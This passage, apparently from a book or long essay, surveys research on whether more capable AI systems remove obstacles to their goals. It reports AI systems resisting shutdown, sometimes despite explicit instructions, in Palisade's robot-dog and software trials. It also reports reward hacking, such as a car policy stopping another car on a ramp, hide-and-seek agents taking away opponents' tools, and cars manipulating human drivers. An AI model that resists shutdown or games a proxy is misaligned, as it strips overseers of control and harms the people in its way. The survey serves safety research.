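The gridworld penalties mostly measure what the agent itself can still do. Suppose a care-home robot moves a walking frame out of its way, and the frame's owner can't get up without it. The owner has lost nearly all their options, but the penalty is small because the robot could easily put the frame back and so has lost almost none of its own.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) measures the loss to others directly. It uses *symbolic planning*, where the planner describes the world as a list of facts, such as whether a square has oil on it, and each action adds or deletes facts. The simplest penalty counts the facts a plan changes beyond those in its goal. This treats harmless and harmful changes alike unless someone weights them differently. Klassen and colleagues therefore also count the goals that other agents could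 achieve before the plan but not after it.

In their example, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route to its factory blocks all three goals, for a score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares on the way. If it cleans the best squares, only the wood is out of reach, for a score of 1. They also count whether the animals' planned routes still work, which raises the score to 2 because the raccoon has to find another way to the fountain.

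The same count would protect the walking frame if "the owner gets up" were on the list of goals. That list is a rudimentary model of the person, since it represents them as having aims. Designers can weight each goal by how likely somebody is to pursue it next, so that the planner minimises the chance of getting in that person's way. But they have to supply the goals. The method also assumes that other agents act only after the robot has finished, so it doesn't cover somebody who steps in front of the robot halfway through.

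All these methods also depend on what the machine's model includes. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) cites work by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar on how a machine's description of the world may include only the features relevant to its task, which limits its ability to learn about side effects and reduce them. If the delivery robot's state has no entry for a bruise, the world with the bruise and the world without it are the same state, and the distance between them is zero. The penalty is β times that distance, so raising β doesn't increase it.

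Models learned from data could make this better or worse. Engineers who wrote a model by hand for one task had to think about which parts of the world mattered, and they wrote the goal to match. Someone giving instructions to a robot with a learned model may not know which facts the model contains, or may expect the robot to fill in the gaps with common sense. But a large learned model may also include facts about vases that nobody thought to mention, and a penalty can then cover them. Klassen and colleagues also discuss asking people which features are safe to change, but this too works only for features in the model. People who choose between several complete plans can reject one because of an effect the model leaves out, though this takes more of their time.

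### Removing the gain

In the rule p × G > c, a penalty raises c. A *path-specific objective* instead reduces G, the gain from removing the obstacle. Designers mark part of the state as delicate, meaning the machine should not use it as a means to an end. They then score each action only on the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this removes the instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

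Suppose the delicate part is the position of the pedestrian's arm. Pushing it aside would cut the delivery time from 30 seconds to 10. The path-specific score instead uses the delivery time with the arm where it would have been without the push, which is still 30 seconds. Pushing therefore gains the robot nothing, and even a slight drawback makes it a bad choice. A stronger motor would raise p, the chance that the push works, but the expected gain would still be p × 0 = 0. Under a fixed penalty, by contrast, a more capable robot may gain enough from pushing to outweigh the penalty.

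The method doesn't discourage accidents. If the robot's wheel catches the pedestrian's foot, the path-specific score doesn't go down, so the robot still needs a penalty for accidents. Designers also have to name the delicate parts in advance, which brings back some of the problems with lists.

The robot must also predict correctly what the delicate part would have done by itself. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian is about to lower the arm. The robot then scores driving on as if the way were clear, so the trip appears to take 10 seconds. The robot drives into the arm despite having no incentive to move it.

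## Simulations that vary the capability of the system

A better model of the pedestrian would have stopped that robot from driving into the arm. But a more capable machine may also be better at getting people out of its way. Simulations can help separate these effects because researchers can change one of a machine's abilities without changing its objective.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early direct test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and scored them on a *true reward* not used in training. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy does well on the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

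### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four simulators:

- **Traffic:** the policy sets the acceleration of one or a few cars among simulated human drivers, and observes only the cars directly ahead and behind.
- **Pandemic:** each day the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules, using test results instead of the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose:** every five minutes the policy chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
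- **Riverraid:** the policy flies a plane over a river in an old Atari game.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of journey time, or measured the right thing over too small an area. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator.

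| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | no | no |
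| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at some network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, and three of the five failures came from one simulator, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail.

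Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities, each in a single simulator. In the traffic simulator, finer control of the car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues class that proxy as harmless in their overall results, which are based mainly on varying network size. So a proxy that seems harmless when one kind of capability increases can still lead to a lower true reward when another kind does.

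### The car on the ramp

The clearest failure happened where a ramp joins a motorway:

1. The designers want short journeys on average, but they reward high average speed.
2. Cars on the main road greatly outnumber cars on the ramp.
3. When the controlled car merges, cars on the main road have to slow down, which lowers the average speed.
4. Smaller networks learn to merge anyway and slow the other cars slightly.
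5. Larger networks learn to stop the controlled car on the ramp. Traffic on the main road speeds up, and the people in the stopped car are stuck.

Suppose there are nine cars on a 1-kilometre stretch of main road and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second, even counting the stopped car as zero. But if the stopped car takes 10 minutes to get through, the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to (9 × 40 + 600) ÷ 10 = 96 seconds. The average journey time is worse than before whenever the stopped car takes longer than 140 seconds.

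The merging car was an obstacle to the policy's objective, and the policy removed it by keeping it off the road. The policy could do this without any information about where the passengers wanted to go. Stopping a car takes no skill, so the smaller networks could have done it too. The larger networks controlled the same engine, brakes and sensors as the smaller ones, and were better only at finding a high-scoring way to use them.

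Under the rule p × G > c, a gradual improvement can cause a sudden change in behaviour, because a robot starts to push only once p passes the threshold c/G. Someone who tested the robot only below that threshold would have seen no pushing.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The best detector on the ramp task scored 71.4%.

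### When more capability did no harm

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Both rewards rose with network size, even though these aims seem opposed, because larger networks steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which kept it alive but stopped it from advancing.

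Greater capability also did no harm in the traffic simulation when the proxy penalised acceleration too little, or in the pandemic simulation when the proxy gave health too little weight. When a proxy and the true reward are very closely correlated, pursuing one also tends to improve the other. A moderate correlation is not enough, since most of the proxies that failed were still positively correlated with the true reward.

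A fall in true reward doesn't always mean that someone was harmed. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward counted only money, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Although one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Plenty of patients would prefer the lower risk despite the higher cost.

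### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use facts like this to prevent reward hacking. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds do go with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good proxy. (Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the ramp case, but they measured it on policies from their own training runs.) The relationship breaks down when a policy gets into situations that ordinary drivers avoid. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise

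proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ².

The penalty compares the policy with a *base policy*, which in the traffic simulation follows a common model of human driving. Under the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the base policy has the car standing on the ramp 1% of the time. A new policy that keeps the car there 2% of the time has a χ² of about 0.01 and a penalty of 0.08σ. One that keeps it there half the time has a χ² of about 24 and a penalty of 3.9σ, so it would have to raise the proxy reward by almost four standard deviations to offset the penalty.

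The table shows the true reward in three of the simulators. Higher (less negative) values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, best of six penalties | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
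| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, the best penalty closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising only differences in individual actions was less reliable. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but can eventually take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

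The approach avoids one problem with penalties for side effects, because it compares the machine with a normal driver instead of a car that nobody is steering. It also inherits whatever the base policy does, so if human drivers routinely cut across a cycle lane, a policy that does the same incurs no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that in practice Laidlaw and colleagues' method gave too little training to a second neural network, which estimates how unusual each situation is. As a result, the policy still entered some situations that the base policy rarely or never did. Training that network more reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst true reward that would still have a correlation of r with the proxy, and these policies did better in the worst case than Laidlaw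 and colleagues' did. A version that assumed the designers had listed every relevant feature lost some of its advantage when the test used features missing from its training.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by checking the true reward, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, designers usually can't do. Liu and colleagues avoided checking the true reward but had no reliable way to choose r. Neither group varied the policy's capability. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee covers a policy of any size that stays within situations the base policy visits, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the penalty. A larger network may be better at finding places where that estimate is wrong.

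### Hiding the ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the obstacles were other learning agents. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers were frozen and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Nobody earned points for touching objects.

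| Games played in training | What the agents had learned |
| --- | --- |
| Early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
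| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

The hiders locked the ramps, which removed an obstacle before it could affect them. The designers gave the hiders the positions and speeds of visible opponents and objects, but no model of what the seekers intended. However, the agents' networks had memory and may have learned to predict opponents, so this doesn't prove that the hiders acted without any human-like model of the seekers.

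The game is also a poor guide to machines with ordinary jobs, because each team gained exactly what the other lost. A care-home robot is not rewarded for a resident's difficulties. The game is still relevant because a reward for staying out of sight was enough to teach agents to take away other agents' tools.

In this experiment, capability mostly meant the amount and scale of training. Agents trained on batches of 8,000 or 16,000 sequences of experience, instead of the usual 64,000, never learned to lock the ramps. The AI company OpenAI, in its own account of the work, says this was within the allotted number of games, so the agents might have learned to do so with longer training. Increasing the network's size from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters also made learning 2.2 times as efficient, according to the technology site VentureBeat.

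The skill also did not help in a separate test, where agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents trained on hide-and-seek ended with the same score as agents that started from scratch, and took slightly longer to reach it. An agent can therefore become very good at removing obstacles in one setting without gaining much ability in others.

### Cars that predict a driver's reaction

Would an explicit human model have made these machines more considerate? The merging car that Dragan describes comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. The car's software infers a reward function for the human driver from examples of driving. It predicts how a driver with that reward function would respond to each manoeuvre the car could make, then chooses the one that gives the car the best result after the response.

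Suppose the car needs a gap of 5 metres to merge in front of another driver. The gap will be 2 metres if the driver holds their speed and 10 metres if they brake. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them. If it is given a model of how the driver reacts, it merges in front and relies on them to brake. The model raises the planner's estimate of p in the rule p × G > c from almost zero to almost one, although the car is no faster or stronger.

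The car also blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to encourage a driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these behaviours as signals, and a user study suggested that they could influence real people as intended. Modelling human drivers gave the car new ways to remove an obstacle, by getting the driver to move, and a new way to yield.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), a journal article on the same approach, says that cars that treat drivers as moving obstacles are physically safe but defensive. Merging in front of a driver is safe only if the car correctly predicts that the driver will brake. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, merging in front creates a danger that merging behind would have avoided.

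How a simulated car uses its predictions of other drivers depends on its objective. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, 2018) describes a simulated car with an adjustable "selfishness factor", which sets how much the other driver's reward counts in its plan. The car and a human driver had to merge into each other's lanes. In a study with 21 people and six settings, both merged faster when the setting balanced their rewards. This is a small test of one manoeuvre, but it shows that a car can predict people's reactions without exploiting them.

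### Systematic and random errors

The car on the ramp makes the same mistake every time. A different machine might swerve on one run and freeze on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which type of error dominates as language models become more capable. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Variance divided by total error gives the share of the error that is random, which ranges from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

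Hägele and colleagues gave models the same questions and coding tasks many times, usually at least 30. The random share of their error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error), so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

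This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models will pursue a wrong goal more consistently. But Hägele and colleagues think the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaw, whereas Pan and colleagues deliberately included one. Bias can come from failing to learn the training objective or from a flaw in that objective. Better learning removes only the failure to learn, so Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from the flaw would dominate as models improve. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

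| Model | Bias from the flaw | Bias from imperfect learning | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2 | 4 | 36 | 64 | 64% |
| Larger | 2 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 80% |
| Much larger | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Total error falls from 100 to 45 to 5, while the random share of it rises and then falls. Someone who tested only the first two models would expect the much larger one to be even less consistent.

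Random errors can injure people too, since a robot arm that jerks unpredictably is dangerous even if its objective doesn't favour hitting anyone. Averaging several answers reduces variance in a multiple-choice test, but it can't correct a push that a robot has already made.

Hägele and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues suggesting that different models make more similar errors as they grow more capable. Each model could still be erratic from run to run. The similarity matters when one model supervises another, because the supervisor may miss errors that it would make itself.

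### Why there is no scaling law

A scaling law links one measure of a system's size to one measure of its performance. For language models, prediction error on text falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant. If α were 0.1, ten times as many parameters would cut the error by about 21%. Obstacle removal has no equivalent law, because these studies share no common measure of either capability or obstacle removal.

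| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Network size, training time, control, observation | Proxy and true reward |
| Baker and colleagues | Training time, batch size, network size | Strategies that emerged |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Whether the car models drivers' reactions | Changes in drivers' behaviour |
| Hägele and colleagues | Model size, length of reasoning | Random share of error |

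There is no common scale for comparing a larger network with a model of drivers' reactions. The choice of true reward can also reverse a result. In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep the patient safer therefore fails by Pan and colleagues' standard but succeeds by Laidlaw and colleagues'.

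Sudden changes in behavior make extrapolation even harder. A smooth curve fitted to the smaller networks, whose cars merged, would have predicted that larger networks would merge too, but at a certain size the car stopped on the ramp instead. Pan and colleagues came closest to the experiment needed to establish a scaling law, because they kept each task and proxy fixed while increasing one ability at a time. But the harm in their traffic simulator was a longer journey for the person in the way, which doesn't indicate how often a more capable robot would injure someone.

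## Trials of language models that control robots and software

A language model can run a robot by writing its commands. In the simplest arrangement, software sends the model a task in words and a picture from the robot's camera. The model replies with a command such as "turn left", ordinary control software moves the motors, and the camera takes the next picture. In other robots, the model writes a plan in advance and a lower-level controller carries out the steps. Engineers train a *vision-language-action model* to turn images and an instruction directly into movements of an arm or gripper, without writing commands first.

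Suppose the care-home robot runs on a language model but still has the narrow task of taking the linen to room 12. The earlier planner used only shapes and weights, whereas the model has learned from text what a walking frame is and why its owner needs it. This knowledge could make the robot more careful. The robot may also be able to take more actions, such as asking a nurse for help or using other software on its computer, which would give it more ways to get past an obstacle.

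### What an instruction leaves unsaid

According to Thorstad, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that language models are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal because they consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. Unlike a machine with a hard-coded objective, a language model receives its goal in ordinary words and has learned what people usually mean by them.

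Thorstad illustrates his point about curing cancer with Russell's example of a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He makes a similar reply about goals that go wrong in new settings. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He says any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

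This is a good reply to the coffee robot example, in which the robot's objective contained nothing but coffee. But Thorstad's question asked directly about the terrible act. A working robot has to identify a hazard, such as leaving a knife near a child, without being asked about it and while planning something else, and then choose a plan that avoids it.

### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

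*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the same nine language models judge the safety of single actions and plan longer tasks safely. The models first judged 1,000 actions, half of them unsafe, from written descriptions of household scenes. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe only if the burner is cold. The models then planned 243 longer tasks, such as boiling a potato, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards. Every task had at least one safe solution. A text-based simulator carried out each plan, checking every step for hazards and the state of the room at the end.

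| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Tasks completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Some of the gap arises because one mistake makes a whole plan unsafe. If a model had a 99.2% chance of avoiding each of 12 hazards, independently of the others, it would avoid all of them in about 91% of tasks (0.992¹²). At 96.4% per hazard, the figure drops to 64%.

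But with the basic prompt, Gemini's plans avoided every hazard in only 37% of tasks, compared with its 91% score on the recognition test. The figure rose to 85% when the prompt included written guidelines and examples of safe plans, and the model then had to check its own plan for hazards. The recognition test also included a reminder about safety, which the basic planning prompt lacked. So the model seems to have had most of the relevant knowledge and to have applied much more of it when the prompt drew attention to safety. Checking made some models complete fewer tasks. GPT-5 mini completed 80% without it and 61% with it.

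The scores may overstate how dangerous the models are, since a dirty plate or an open cupboard counts as a hazard, as does metal in a microwave. Hazards left behind at the end accounted for 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks. However, the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models received a complete and accurate description of the room, which a real robot would have to work out from its camera.

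### Better planners and dangerous plans

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to plan from the tendency to avoid danger. In one of their tasks, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. It can achieve the goal by putting the knife either on the table or in a drawer. The model is told that a child is near the table, but not that this makes the table dangerous.

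They gave 23 models 1,044 difficult tasks of this kind. *Planning ability* is the share of tasks on which the model's plan would reach the goal. *Safety awareness* is the share on which the plan avoids the danger, whether or not it would work. Multiplying the two closely approximates the share of tasks that a model completes safely. It follows that the share with a plan that works but is dangerous is roughly

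planning ability × (1 − safety awareness).

The last column of this table applies the formula to five of the models.

| Model | Planning ability | Safety awareness | Working but dangerous plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 99.3% | 56.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.6% | 28% |
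| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% | 19% |

The small Llama model produces almost no workable dangerous plans because almost none of its plans work. The large one is better at avoiding danger, but it produces workable dangerous plans far more often. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 27 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 in safety awareness. For these models, the risk grows with capability, even though the more capable ones are slightly better at avoiding danger.

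This isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 and Gemini plan about as well as DeepSeek's model but avoid danger more often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods made the difference, though the companies publish too little to show which ones. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain the difference by itself, because it raised DeepSeek's planning ability by 48 points while the model's safety awareness stayed within the range of the other open models. Zhang and colleagues tested the proprietary models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

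Models had particular trouble protecting things that were not part of the task. At least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan on 74% of tasks that put surrounding objects or the environment at risk, compared with 65% of tasks that put a person at risk. This is another example of the vase problem, and it occurred even though these models have information about vases.

A longer list of possible actions also made plans less safe. In a test with 50 tasks, the experimenters added 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to the list. GPT-5 mini's planning remained nearly perfect, but its safety awareness fell by 24 points. If this holds more widely, giving a robot more options could make it more dangerous even when it never uses most of them.

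### Force and displaced objects

Written plans don't show how hard a robot pushes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 24 vision-language-action policies in two existing simulators, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens. It left the tasks unchanged and checked each run against limits on the robot's behaviour during the task. The main limits were 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object that wasn't part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object the robot was carrying.

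Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a limit. Five kitchen policies that faced the same starting conditions had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs was close to 50% for all five. The share of runs that succeeded but were unsafe therefore rose from 20.0% for the least successful policy to 37.7% for the most successful.

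In the 18,000 runs that Fan and colleagues compared, 58% of failures broke a limit, against 22% of successes. Within a given set of tasks, the more successful policies also tended to be safer, but only slightly. These results don't show that skill made the robots rougher.

In the kitchens, the robots used excessive force much more often than they displaced objects. The contact force passed 200 newtons in 40% of runs, usually for a fifth of a second or less at a time. Bystander objects moved too far in 5% of the runs that had a limit on such movement. These rates depend heavily on the limits chosen. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons increases the average share of safe kitchen runs from 49% to 77%, and lowering it to 100 reduces the share to 26%. In one task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the task itself may require forceful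 contact.

These scenes contained no people. A small test on a real robot arm covered only two kinds of violation, and 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues also showed that training can make a policy safer. They took pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training on success alone could not have produced this preference, because both runs in each pair succeeded.

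The benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds hazards such as hot pans and fragile objects to ordinary tasks, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates dangerous scenes automatically. A third benchmark, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), covers robots that follow written directions to a destination. The usual scores for this task measure arrival and route efficiency but leave out collisions.

A second model could in principle watch the robot and warn of collisions. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested three models as monitors in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. The best model scored 56% on a measure that counts both missed collisions and false alarms. A human expert scored 74% on the same clips, which suggests the clips were hard to judge, but a monitor this unreliable would be a poor safeguard for people working near a strong robot arm.

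### The patrol robot

In all these tests, the model had to infer what people would object to, but a person pressing an off switch makes the objection much clearer. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog that a language model controlled through camera images and movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room containing a button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would switch the robot off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

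The difference between the two rates may be due to chance. If the physical robot's true rate were also 52%, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven. Ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but too few to show how often it does.

This resembles Russell's kitchen example, with a patrol in place of fetching coffee. An ordinary patrol program would have had no representation of the button or the hand on it, and would have stopped. The language model could remove the obstacle because it had enough general knowledge to connect the button with an unfinished patrol.

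Palisade's larger study used software alone. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of simple problems and learned partway through that its machine was about to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the results for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. These models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

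Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, and awkward for a manufacturer who wants to build the rule in once for every customer. The highest rate of interference in any condition with an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97%.

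### Survival or an unfinished task

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether ambiguous instructions could explain such results, rather than the will to live that headlines tend to suggest. The team built a similar set of problems and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
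| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly.

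The warning about replacement did not make the model less compliant, as it should have if the model had placed much value on its own survival. The model's written reasoning also suggests that it did not. In the failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown, that reasoning included statements that it needed to finish the task or save its work. The last row is also consistent with LeCun's remark in the 2019 debate that a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 runs under the clearer instructions.

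A participant in a one-week AI safety project at BlueDot repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. However, 100 runs without interference are still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Google DeepMind's team concludes that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The team sees this as evidence of a risk of accidents, not of a model with its own agenda, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. In 33% of failures without an instruction and 89% of the smaller number with one, the model's reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that treats the message this way may behave differently when a real person needs it to stop.

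The explanation is convincing for these models, but it doesn't make obstacle removal less of a concern, because a patrol robot could avoid shutdown just to finish its task. Russell's coffee robot also had no survival instinct, and it pressed the button because its task was unfinished. In the online discussion of the post, one commenter argued that clear instructions can patch the cases people have thought of, but not the many others that would help a model with its task. One of the investigators replied that the results fit a *narrow* form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, but were no longer evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

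Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much from Palisade's software study about catastrophes:

- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble after an explicit instruction came from one model, Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's tests.

These objections are fair against a claim about the end of humanity, but weaker against a claim about machinery. A person may press the button because the robot is standing on somebody's hand, and will not have time to explain which instruction takes priority.

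### Comparing one generation with the next

Capability alone doesn't predict how a model responds to a shutdown. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were among the three most capable models in Palisade's study, but after the same plain instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 72% of trials and GPT-5 in none. The models needed some capability to interfere, but whether they did depended more on how well they followed instructions.

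In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that in simulated tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unrequested actions outside the scope of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This is a reason to watch the next model closely, but two models are too few to show a trend. The models may differ in their training and safeguards as well as their capability, and any of these could have caused the difference.

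Fan and colleagues tested robot policies that included several successive versions from GR00T and π₀, two families of vision-language-action models. The results across versions show that a single comparison can be misleading.

| Versions | Tasks | Success | Safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₀ to π₀.₅ | Tabletop | 93.9% to 96.6% | 77.5% to 77.6% |
| π₀ to π₀.₅ | Kitchen | 32.4% to 42.3% | 44.1% to 51.2% |
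| GR00T N1.5 to N1.6 | Kitchen | 47.2% to 53.6% | 40.7% to 51.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 to N1.7 | Tabletop | 97.1% to 94.2% | 78.4% to 72.0% |

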